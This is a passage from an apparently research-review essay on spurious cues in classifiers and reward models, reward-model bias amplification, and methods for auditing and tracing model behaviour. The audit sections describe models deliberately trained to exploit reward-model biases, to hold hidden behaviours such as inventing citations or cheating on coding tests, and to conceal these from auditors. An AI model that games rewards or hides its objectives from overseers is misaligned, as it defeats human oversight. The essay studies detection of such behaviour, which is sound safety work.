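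How well a cue can be removed also depends on how the autoencoder was trained. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a modified training method gave better removal scores on Pythia-160M than the standard one at every level of sparsity tested. A failed removal may therefore be due to the autoencoder, rather than to the classifier's reliance on the cue being hard to fix.

### Whether the scores find the features that matter

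People can inspect only a few dozen features, so the procedure depends on scores that pick the right ones. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared such scores with the effects of changing the features. They trained sentiment classifiers on SAE features of GPT-2 Small and scored 116 features with three attribution methods. Then they raised each feature in turn and measured how much this shifted the language model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful".

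For the nonlinear classifier, the three methods agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But they correlated at only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects, and none significantly predicted their direction. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they have found the features that matter.

The study is weaker evidence against SHIFT than it may seem. The scores explained the sentiment classifier, but the experiment measured the language model's choice of words, and a feature can matter for one and not the other. Marks and colleagues estimated effects on the classifier they wanted to repair. They also compared a one-point version of their estimate, which takes less computation, with the true effects. It was accurate except in the earliest layers, where it was too low, so they used ten points instead.

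The best way to pick features may also depend on the bias. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tried to reduce stereotypes in Gemma-2-9B without harming its ability to recognise demographic groups. Features chosen by attribution worked for stereotypes that link professions to race and gender, while features chosen by correlation worked better for bias about education.

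Linear probes make it easier to decide whether a cue needs removing. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) trained one probe for the task and one for a planted shortcut, then measured the cosine similarity between their directions. When the directions overlapped, as they did when capital letters indicated a negative review, penalising the overlap during training raised accuracy on clean reviews by 10 points. The penalty didn't help when the directions were almost perpendicular, as with a speaker label in front of each review.

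Singh concludes that a shortcut is most harmful when its direction aligns with the task's. But one of the two models, Llama 3.2 1B, was about 30 points less accurate on reviews without the speaker label, even though the similarity between the two directions was only 0.007. Low similarity therefore doesn't show that a model ignores the cue, and editing the inputs is a safer test. Editing can also prevent pointless repairs. Ravuru and Srivastava tried to correct sentiment classifiers for cues that had failed their removal test, and the correction didn't help.

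### Reading a dataset through its features

The biology detector suggests a use for readable features besides repair. An overseer can run a labelled dataset through a language model, list the features that are active much more often with one label than with the other, and read the examples that activate them. This measures the association between features and labels, so it doesn't require the developer's classifier. Any open model with a published autoencoder would work if the autoencoder has the relevant features.

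If the classifier is available, the overseer can also see which of those features coincide with its errors. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for doing this. For each feature, it shows example passages, the classifier's right and wrong answers on texts that activate the feature, and the predicted probability of each class at different activation levels. Users can also enter their own text to check whether a feature responds as its label suggests. This check is useful because even autoencoders with partly random weights can produce features that seem meaningful.

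Simpler tools may find the same problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that autoencoders at first seemed promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but that simple methods without them then gave similar results. Bricken and colleagues argue that counting words misses more abstract patterns. Academic formatting is a plausible example, because a request can ask for it in many ways. An overseer could reasonably start with word counts, then use features to look for what they miss.

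The comparison should include text from the setting where the classifier will be used. If a feature appears mostly in examples labeled "harmless" in the synthetic data, but is equally common in harmful and harmless requests from real users, it is a cue to test first.

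## Reward models: slight preferences in the data, stronger ones in the model

The classifiers in the last section learned from labels such as "nurse" or "harmful". A *reward model*, which scores another model's answers, learns from comparisons. People (or sometimes language models) choose the better of two answers to the same request, and developers train the reward model to score the chosen answer higher. The reasons for these choices aren't recorded, so anything that chosen answers tend to have in common, such as bullet points or a confident tone, can raise the score.

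The usual training method, described in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), turns the scores r₁ and r₂ of two answers into a probability that the first one wins:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose people choose the list in two thirds of the pairs that differ only in formatting. The best fit then gives lists a bonus of ln 2, or about 0.69 points, because that makes P two thirds.

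Developers then train a chatbot to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the chatbot they started with. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, restate the known solution to this problem. The ideal chatbot gives each answer a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(score/β).

If β is 0.2, the bonus multiplies the odds of a list by e^(0.69/0.2), which is 32. A chatbot that used lists in 20 per cent of its answers would then use them in 89 per cent, other things being equal. The reward model in this example matches people's preference exactly, so optimisation alone has turned a mild preference for lists into near-constant use of them.

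Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, observed this kind of spread in two small language models. Training against a reward model lengthened the average answer from 274 to 331 words in one and from 301 to 318 in the other. A judge model also rated both as more *sycophantic*, meaning that they flattered or agreed with the user more. The researchers then edited the reward model's final layer to weaken its reliance on such cues and repeated the training. The answers now averaged 285 and 291 words, and both models were less sycophantic than they had been before either run. Only the reward model differed between the two runs, so it caused the difference in length and sycophancy.

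### Five cues, edited one at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured the training data, the reward models and people's preferences separately. They studied length, structure (list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). Their four reward models were all trained on Skywork, an open collection of preference pairs.

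For each cue, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add the cue, and then rewrote the result to remove it. The comparison used the two rewrites and left out the original. GPT-4o may change other things whenever it rewrites a text, such as the tone, and comparing a rewrite with an original would mix those changes with the cue. Since both answers are rewrites, these side effects should largely cancel.

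However, side effects that occur in only one direction don't cancel. In the published example for vagueness, the specific answer is continuous prose and the vague one is a series of points with headings. A reward model that favours lists could score the vague answer higher because of its layout.

The researchers calculated two scores from these pairs. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer with the cue. *Miscalibration* is the share in which the reward model and the majority of three human raters pick different answers. If the model and the majority of raters each pick the jargon answer in 50 of 100 pairs, their skews match, but miscalibration could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

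The reward models picked the longer answer in 60.1 per cent of pairs, while people picked it in 33.7 per cent. For jargon, the rates were 47.5 per cent for the models and 20.9 per cent for people. For structure, the models' rate was 89.5 per cent, about the same as people's. The reward models were also close to people on sycophancy. But three general-purpose language models used as judges picked the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

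Miscalibration averaged 39.4 per cent, ranging from 12.6 per cent for structure to above 50 per cent for jargon and vagueness. Part of it reflects disagreement among the raters. The agreement score counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds, so three raters choosing at random between the two answers would average 75 per cent. The actual raters averaged 71.9 per cent for length and 74.1 per cent for sycophancy, though they could also answer "tie", which may explain some of the disagreement. For these two cues, the majority verdict is weak evidence of which answer is better in any one pair, so even a good reward model would often disagree with it.

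The vagueness judgements were more consistent, at 85.7 per cent, but three of the researchers made them, because the questions required expertise in language processing. They knew what the study was about and could probably recognise the vague answers.

### Did training amplify the data's bias?

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 Skywork pairs to see what the reward models could have learned from them. When only one answer was structured, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent.

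For each cue, the researchers also correlated how much two answers differed in that cue with which answer was chosen. On the edited pairs, the average correlation across the five cues was +0.36 for the reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. The researchers suggest that reward models may amplify subtle artifacts in the training data into stronger preferences.

The figures for structure and jargon don't show this. The models chose structure 89.5 per cent of the time, far above the 65.5 per cent in the data, but people judging the edited pairs chose it just as often, so the rise probably comes from the edited pairs, where little except the formatting differs. For jargon, the models' rate is slightly below the rate in the data. The large gap is between the models and the new raters, who chose jargon in only 19 of 91 pairs. Their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 30 per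 cent, so sampling error can't explain the gap, but a change of raters or of answers could. In ordinary pairs, jargon may often accompany real expertise, whereas in the edited pairs it only makes the same content harder to read. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people noticed the cues more when they were isolated.

Skew can also overstate amplification, because it records only which answer scored higher, not by how much. Suppose a reward model has learned from the data that a structured answer wins with a probability of 65.5 per cent. It gives structure a bonus of 0.64 points, so if two answers differ in nothing else, the structured one always scores higher. The model's skew is 100 per cent, although it has not amplified the preference in the data. The correlations have the same problem, because they too record only which answer scored higher. A fairer comparison would convert the average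 score difference into a probability with the formula above.

Length is the most puzzling case. The researchers report that the correlation between length and people's choices was about the same in the training data as on the edited pairs, where people usually chose the shorter answer. If so, the training labels didn't favour long answers overall, and the models can't have learned their preference for long answers by exaggerating one in the labels. The preference may come from the pretrained language models that the reward models were built on. It could also come from the data, if people favoured long answers over short ones of similar quality but many of the long answers were bad.

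The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that these reward models weigh length, jargon and vagueness differently from the new raters. To find out why, someone could ask those raters to judge a sample of the original training pairs. If they also rejected jargon there, the gap would come from a difference between them and the original annotators, but if they chose it about half the time, the gap would come from the edited answers.

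A more direct test changes the labels and holds everything else fixed. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) did this with job recommendations in *From Constitutions to Control*. They flipped a growing share of the choices that went against gender stereotypes, trained reward models on the altered labels, and fine-tuned chatbots on the answers that scored highest. With ordinary reward models, the chatbots' recommendations became more stereotyped as the share of flipped labels grew. The effect extended to film recommendations, which were not part of the training.

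This is strong evidence that bias in preference labels can cause bias in the final chatbot. But the researchers say ordinary reward models largely replicate the bias in the labels, which falls short of amplifying it. Another kind of reward model, which adds up weighted scores on written criteria, transmitted much less of the bias from the same labels. One of its criteria records whether an answer treats men and women differently, but none records which group benefits, so the model has little way to represent the stereotype.

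### Retraining on counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct their reward models with new training pairs. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given cue and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per cue, with some ordinary pairs added for structure and jargon. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

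| Cue | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved. The models had already matched people on structure, so the correction pushed them about 10 points below the human level.

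The new pairs make such overcorrection likely because the cue appears only in the losing answer. This teaches a model to penalize the cue, when the aim is for the model to ignore it. Gururangan and colleagues warned about this kind of new artifact in sentence-pair data. Adding the cue to some winning answers too would be safer.

The success with vagueness and jargon is also weak evidence about where the problem came from. Training on pairs in which jargon always loses would lower the score for jargon whether the reliance came from Skywork or from pretraining. To show that Skywork was the cause, the researchers would have to remove the association from it and train new reward models from scratch.

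### A preference that people share

A reward model that favours lists as often as people do is predicting people's choices correctly. If the developer wants answers that people find easy to read, list formatting is a legitimate cue. Sycophancy is different, because most developers would want a chatbot to correct a mistaken user even if raters liked being agreed with. Matching the raters is therefore a sensible standard only for qualities where the developer accepts their judgement.

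The size of the bonus matters too. People may reasonably prefer the list when two answers are equally good, but few would want formatting to outweigh correctness. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, measures this by pairing correct answers with incorrect ones. In its Easy pairs the correct answer has the better formatting, in Normal pairs the formatting is the same, and in Hard pairs the incorrect answer has the better formatting.

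*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B. Their accuracy averaged 88.1 per cent on the Easy pairs and 46.2 per cent on the Hard ones. On average, they scored the wrong answer higher in more than half of the Hard comparisons, which is a flaw by almost any standard, even if people like lists.

The researchers tried to correct the reward model's preference for formatting with sparse autoencoder features, without retraining the model. They generated 500 answers in two versions with the same words, one with formatting such as headings and bold type and one in plain text. They chose ten features that were consistently more active on the formatted versions, then set those features to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. On average, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the Hard pairs but fell by 5.1 points on the Easy pairs, where formatting had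 been helping, and by 1.0 on the Normal ones. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank by less than a third, from 41.9 to 29.5 points.

Using the features helped limit the loss of accuracy. When the researchers instead subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain activations, overall accuracy fell to between 47.6 and 59.5 per cent, close to chance.

The researchers also took the ten features found in one reward model and switched them off in the other five. Accuracy on the Hard pairs rose in all five, and the researchers conclude that the bias comes from representations the models share rather than from each model's training. That doesn't follow, because models with the same base can all detect formatting and still differ in how much it adds to the score. Switching off the same features also had very different effects from one model to another. In the Tulu reward model, it raised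 Hard accuracy from 33.9 to 62.3 per cent but cut Easy accuracy from 91.9 to 54.2 per cent.

### Cues in the benchmark

RM-Bench controls formatting on purpose, but other benchmarks may contain cues that nobody planned. Ravuru and Srivastava applied their automated search for surface rules to RewardBench2, a six-part collection of human preferences. In the Focus part, nine of the ten strongest cues concerned form, mainly length and formatting, and they marked the rejected answers. The verdict was associated with headings in the factual questions and with a teacher-like opening phrase in mathematics. Length mattered even in the Ties part, with an odds ratio of 2.0. In the part that tests precise instructions, none of 95 candidate rules passed, which may mean only that the cues there can't be written as simple rules.

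The strongest association was in the safety part, where apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 and predicted the verdict perfectly in the sample. This association may be largely legitimate, because refusing is the right answer if the requests are harmful, much as "terrible" is real evidence of a bad review. The apology is less relevant, so a useful edit would keep the refusal and remove the apology.

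Ravuru and Srivastava present these findings as known biases of reward models, but they tested no reward model on this data. RewardBench2 is also a test set, so its associations don't explain what any model learned in training, but they do affect how to interpret a model's score. A reward model that favours long answers should do badly on Focus, while one that favours short answers could do well without judging the content.

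### When correcting one cue strengthens another

Even a correction that passes every test on fixed answers can have side effects once a chatbot trains against the corrected scores. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

new score = old score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100.

As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became a worse predictor of whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

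The researchers call this *reward bias substitution*. They argue that the length penalty discourages hedging, which takes up words, and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway. This plausibly explains the rise in confidence. The much larger fall in accuracy may have a simpler cause, which is that a chatbot trained to be brief may leave out steps that help it find the answer. Training with the length penalty but without the reward model would show how much of the fall comes from brevity.

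A small calculation shows how removing one cue can strengthen another. Suppose the score is c₁ × length + c₂ × confidence, and the starting chatbot's answers vary in both according to a bell curve. Under the formula for the ideal chatbot, training shifts average confidence by

(c₁ × covariance + c₂ × variance of confidence) / β,

where the covariance is positive if the starting chatbot's longer answers are also its more confident ones. Let c₁, c₂, β and the variance all be 1. If the covariance is −0.5, so that short answers sound more confident, confidence rises by 0.5. Now remove length from the score by setting c₁ to 0. Confidence rises by 1 instead, because the reward for length was holding it back. If the covariance is 0, the same correction has no effect on confidence.

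The side effect therefore depends on the starting chatbot as well as on the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues use this to prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, or from an overcorrection that lowers quality. They construct four starting chatbots that produce different results after training, even though every score on the fixed set is identical, including scores that use the true quality of each answer. Measuring the trained chatbots' own answers does distinguish the outcomes, if the developer tracks the other cues as well as quality. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported information to do this.

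They also tested a published correction for length. Across all the answers in AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But a chatbot's training compares answers to the same request. Among answers to the same request, four of the five reward models now scored longer answers lower, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

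### What a developer should report

A developer should state how often annotators chose the answer with a cue when the other answer lacked it, how many such pairs the preference data contains, and whether the annotators were people or models. The same rate for pairs whose answers are similar in quality would be more informative, because it helps separate a preference for the cue from a preference for whatever accompanies it.

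A report on a reward model should include results on edited pairs, with the average score difference as well as the skew, so that readers can tell a slight bonus from one that outweighs correctness. People who don't know which cue is being tested should judge the same pairs, and the report should include how often they agreed. A developer that rejects the raters' preference, as with sycophancy, should state what standard it uses instead.

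Reward models built from written criteria make part of this easier. When Gaebler and colleagues fitted one to the choices of the language model Gemma, sycophancy received a positive weight, even though Gemma's instructions discouraged it. They could see the weight and reverse it. To find the same problem in an ordinary reward model, they would have needed to test it with edited answers.

If the developer has corrected a cue, the report should also compare chatbots trained with the old and new scores. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two different starting chatbots and tracking accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy. They also ask for the spread of the scores before and after the correction, because doubling every score doesn't change the rankings but affects training the same way as halving β. Even a complete report can rule out substitution only for the cues it tracks.

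## Auditing a model whose flaw was put into its training data

Researchers who plant a shortcut usually know what to look for when they test for it. In a *blind audit*, one group plants a flaw and another has to find it without being told what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025 by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes such an audit of a language model trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models. The researchers who planted the flaw knew its true cause.

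### How the flaw got in

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B. It has three stages:

1. The model trains on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring answers higher if they recommend films or contain unnecessary decimal places.
2. Preference training rewards answers that exploit these biases.
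3. Further preference training rewards answers that conceal the objective when somebody asks about it.

The researchers left five biases out of the second stage, and the model came to exploit those more often too. Such specific habits almost certainly came from the documents, so the data were responsible.

The model generalised less well to the biases the researchers had left out when they fine-tuned it on high-scoring answers alone than when they also included low-scoring ones for comparison. The documents were the same in both cases, but the second-stage examples differed as well as the training method.

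### What the auditors could see

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the original model found its hidden objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes the outcome to access. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send prompts through an API failed. Only one team worked under that restriction, so its failure could also be due to skill or luck.

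An auditor who sees only a model's answers can ask for many recipes, count how often the model adds chocolate where it doesn't belong, and compare that rate with other models'. But the answers don't show what the chocolate has in common with film recommendations and advice to vote. *Split Personality Training* (2026) argues that outside reviewers can't detect the biases from outputs at all, because the biases are artificial. That claim seems too strong for the odder habits, though it is probably true of a film recommendation at the end of a friendly answer.

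Unusual prompts sometimes revealed more. In the original study, 1.2 per cent of samples contained information about the biases when the model wrote the user's next message, and 11.4 per cent did when it continued a text about "the assistant". Even at 1.2 per cent, 100 samples have a 70 per cent chance of including at least one with such information. But in Sheshadri and colleagues' replication, both rates were close to zero after the concealment training.

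Auditors with access to the weights and data can look for what the habits have in common. In the replication, the researchers examined the 20 SAE features that were most active at the token marking the assistant's turn. One was also active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film, adding decimal places or encouraging people to vote. It was also active on the training documents that describe the biases. An auditor who noticed this feature could search the training data for the texts that activate it and read about the flaw there.

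The researchers already knew the flaw when they picked out this feature, and they are unsure whether it would have helped a blind team. In the unmodified Llama, the feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so its usual label would have revealed little about the flaw. Searching the data was also unusually productive because the documents state the flaw in words, whereas no file in PASCAL VOC states that a copyright tag indicates a horse.

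Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives better evidence that the two tools work well together. Language-model agents repeated the audit with chat, interpretability tools and a semantic search, which finds training texts by meaning rather than exact words. The interpretability tools and the search were key to finding the objective. A single agent found it in 13 per cent of attempts and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised the rate to 42 per cent. Anthropic used this audit while developing the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar flaw.

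### Fifty-six more models

*AuditBench* tests whether such results hold for other flaws. It contains 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russian interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour either with documents that describe it or with conversations that demonstrate it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess.

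An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run. With ordinary chat alone, it guessed the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most useful additional tools used another model to write many varied prompts. Success rose to 58.0 per cent when these prompts were raw text for the audited model to continue, 53.2 per cent when the audited model had to write the user's messages, and 51.6 per cent when the tool fixed the opening words of the audited model's answers. SAEs helped little overall.

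This seems to contradict the 2025 audit, but the agents in *AuditBench* couldn't search the training data, so the benchmark doesn't test the combination that worked there. The agents also used some tools badly. On a model that cheats on programming tests, SAE features pointed to the format of competition problems, but the agents still asked generic coding questions. A more capable agent might get more from the same features.

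SAEs did help in particular cases. For example, one model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, although it did so in 15 of 16 with two of the prompting tools.

The way the flaw was trained in mattered as much as the choice of tool. The agent's success rate, averaged over all tools, was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. It was 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, and no tool improved on ordinary chat there by more than 2.1 percentage points. When the tool had the model continue raw text, the agent succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on the easiest group, probably because this reproduces the format of the documents. An audit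 that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because nobody knows in advance which group a natural flaw would resemble.

### What queries can settle

Querying a small model with a fixed list of inputs may be enough to find a flaw in it. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes. They made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a reversed risk factor or an implausible jump in risk at a certain age. GPT-6 Astra could get predictions from each model but couldn't see inside it. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of them.

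The prompt named the three kinds of flaw that Liu and Yang had planted, so the result doesn't show how well the method would find an unexpected kind. A program could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60 per cent of those failed. Most of the failures were real problems that fell below the threshold, but 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something the program couldn't find in the model at all.

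The experiment also shows why an auditor can't tell from queries where a flaw came from. Liu and Yang added each flaw to the output of a finished model, so neither the training data nor the learner had caused it. The predictions would have looked the same if the flaw had come from mislabelled patients.

Goyal and colleagues measured how useful access is for three other audit tasks. The first was to estimate how much a classifier's average predictions differ between two groups. More queries and a larger auditing model helped most, because the predictions already contain the necessary information.

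They also tested whether an auditor could catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the predictions did no better than guessing, no matter how many queries it made. Seeing the model's internal layers helped considerably.

The third task was to detect lies by language models. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Detectors with access to that one layer scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts, compared with 0.90 for detectors without it that had 3,000. But detectors with full access averaged 0.67 on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on, compared with 0.99 on the kind they had. Like the evaluation-awareness probes, they may have learned cues specific to their training examples.

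The study uses "data" to mean queries and responses, so it doesn't measure how useful access to a model's training data is. Access to training data matters most for finding the cause of a flaw.

### Tracing a behaviour to its examples

A search finds training examples that resemble a behaviour, but these needn't be the ones that caused it. Influence functions, which Adebayo and colleagues used to rank training pictures, instead estimate the effect of giving an example more weight. For a training example z and an output f, the usual formula is

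influence(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the direction of change in the model's weights that increases the loss on z. H describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the trained weights, and ∇f describes how the output changes as the weights change.

Suppose a model has a single weight, with ∇L(z) = −2, H = 400 and ∇f = 3. Counting z twice would shift the weight by 2/400 = 0.005 and raise the output by 3 × 0.005 = 0.015. Removing z would lower the output by about the same amount.

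The formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum and that the loss is roughly quadratic nearby. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) notes that the formula works well for linear models but can perform poorly for deep networks. H is too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers must approximate it. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds that estimates can mix an example's effect with the randomness of a single training run.

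The output f is often the loss on one answer. If that answer flatters the user, the top-ranked examples may share its topic or wording rather than its flattery. Three methods from 2026 replace f with something closer to what an auditor wants to explain.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) use the activation along a direction that represents a concept, such as a probe or an SAE feature. They fine-tuned two language models on datasets in which half the examples contained faults such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Such training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated topics.

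The researchers then ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" or a "sycophancy" direction and retrained the models. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the trait, as scored by a judge model, while training only on those examples raised it. These results are good evidence that the highest-ranked examples cause the behaviour.

A quicker version ranks examples by how strongly their activations point in the chosen direction. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full calculation, and often did about as well as ordinary influence functions. But it may rank an example highly even if the model would have written something similar without training on it. Both versions also depend on the direction being right. If a probe has learned to detect benchmark format, the ranking will probably favor examples in that format.

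*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traces an internal component instead. Its main example is the *induction head*, which helps a model continue repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. In the formula, f becomes a score for how well the head does this, and the calculation covers only the head's weights.

The most influential examples were repetitive texts such as XML and LaTeX code. Chen and colleagues retrained models with 14 to 160 million parameters, leaving out or repeating up to 10 per cent of the examples. Removing influential examples delayed the formation of the heads and repeating them sped it up, while random changes of the same size had little effect.

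The heads still reached similar scores eventually either way. They even made some progress when the researchers ignored a random 95 per cent of the examples. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads come from the training data as a whole. If a shortcut has equally broad support in the data, deleting the worst examples may only delay it.

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) summarise a model's refusal behaviour with a linear formula that uses 75 SAE features to predict how likely Llama-3.2-3B is to refuse a request. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, they estimated how one training step would change the formula's coefficients. An example can change the coefficients by altering the features that a request activates or how readily the model refuses when those features are active.

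Retraining without the examples that mainly affected unintended features raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points over training on the full dataset. That is encouraging, but the formula is a poor summary of the model. The formula predicted refusals with 69.6 per cent accuracy on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, compared with 68.0 per cent for always giving the more common answer.

These retraining experiments all used models much smaller than the largest current ones. Chen and colleagues also calculated influences for a model with 7 billion parameters but did not retrain it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler tool, OLMoTrace, which finds exact matches between an output and the training text. The paper does not claim to estimate causal influence across trillions of words. A match shows what the model could have seen, but the model might have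 given the same answer without it.

Another approach is to design a model so that its outputs are easier to trace. Ley and colleagues built language models that form each prediction partly from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training passages. Tracing was about 500 times faster than standard methods using the same amount of memory. The largest of these models has 1.6 billion parameters, and the design doesn't help audit an already-trained model.

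### Keeping the data and changing the learner

All the methods above are used to find which data matter to one learner. *MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) keeps the dataset fixed and compares two learners, and no one has to guess beforehand which cue they treat differently.

For each learner, they train many models on random parts of the dataset. For each test picture, they then fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which training examples were included. Its coefficients, called a *datamodel*, show how much each training example matters to that picture. The method compares the two learners' datamodels in four steps:

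1. Scale each datamodel to length 1.
2. Subtract from the first learner's datamodel the part that points in the same direction as the second's.
3. Look for patterns in what remains across the test pictures, and group the pictures that share a pattern.
4. Have a person guess the cue that the pictures in a group share, add it to other pictures, and measure how both learners' models respond.

As a made-up example, suppose the training set has only two pictures, a spider on a web and a spider on a leaf. For some test picture, the first learner's datamodel is (0.8, 0.6) and the second's is (0, 1). Subtracting the shared part, 0.6 × (0, 1), from the first datamodel leaves (0.8, 0). Only the first learner depends on the picture of the spider on the web, so the web is a cue worth testing.

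Shah and colleagues found this cue when they compared image classifiers trained with and without augmentation, which here meant random crops and mirror images. They also compared networks that differed in pretraining or learning rate. The table shows how much adding a cue to random pictures changed the models' average confidence in a label, in per cent:

| Cue added | Label | Change with one learner | Change with the other |
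|---|---|---|---|
| Spider web | spider | +15 (augmentation) | +1 (no augmentation) |
| Yellow patch | landbird | +12 (trained from scratch) | −4 (pretrained) |
| Human face | landbird | −1 (trained from scratch) | +4 (pretrained) |
| Window-like pattern | truck | +7 (lower learning rate) | +2 (higher learning rate) |

The augmented models relied more on the web but were more accurate, at 89 per cent compared with 81. They may have relied on it more because a random crop can cut out the spider and leave the web. This explanation fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that random crops encourage the use of texture. A web is fairly good evidence of a spider, so whether relying on it is a flaw depends on the task.

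The two learners had the same photographs and labels, so the difference between +15 and +1 comes from the learner. But the comparison can't reveal a shortcut that both learners use equally, because step 2 removes whatever they share.

The method takes a lot of compute. Park and colleagues report that accurate datamodels may require training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models. Their own method, TRAK, needs only a handful and was 100 to 1,000 times faster for an image classifier and for BERT. TRAK could greatly reduce the compute needed for comparisons like Shah and colleagues', but the largest language model Park and colleagues trace with it has 300 million parameters.

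Shah and colleagues' three comparisons all use image classifiers. For a current large language model, even a few extra training runs would be a major expense, and Ley and colleagues consider averaging over many runs prohibitive. But only the search for unknown cues needs the datamodels. A developer who already suspects a cue can train a few smaller models with each learner and test them directly on the edited inputs, although smaller models may not share the large one's shortcuts.

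### Whether the law gives outsiders enough access

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets rules for the training, validation and test data of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Providers must keep track of where the data came from and how people labelled and cleaned it. They must also look for gaps and for biases likely to cause harm or discrimination, and take steps against those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

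A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

Article 10 mainly concerns associations in the data. A provider could balance a dataset carefully and still train a model that relies on the cue, as Puli and colleagues' linear classifier shows. The Act separately requires accuracy and robustness, so a regulator also has grounds to ask for results on edited inputs.

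Article 10 doesn't give the public a right to see the data. Under Article 74, the national authorities that supervise the market can obtain the documentation and datasets, and under stricter conditions the source code. They could then count associations and search the training examples. To retrain the model, they would also need the provider's full training setup and a lot of computing power. If the system uses someone else's pretrained model, the provider may never have had the original data. Neither article gives a hospital or an academic this access, so they would usually have to rely on querying the system.

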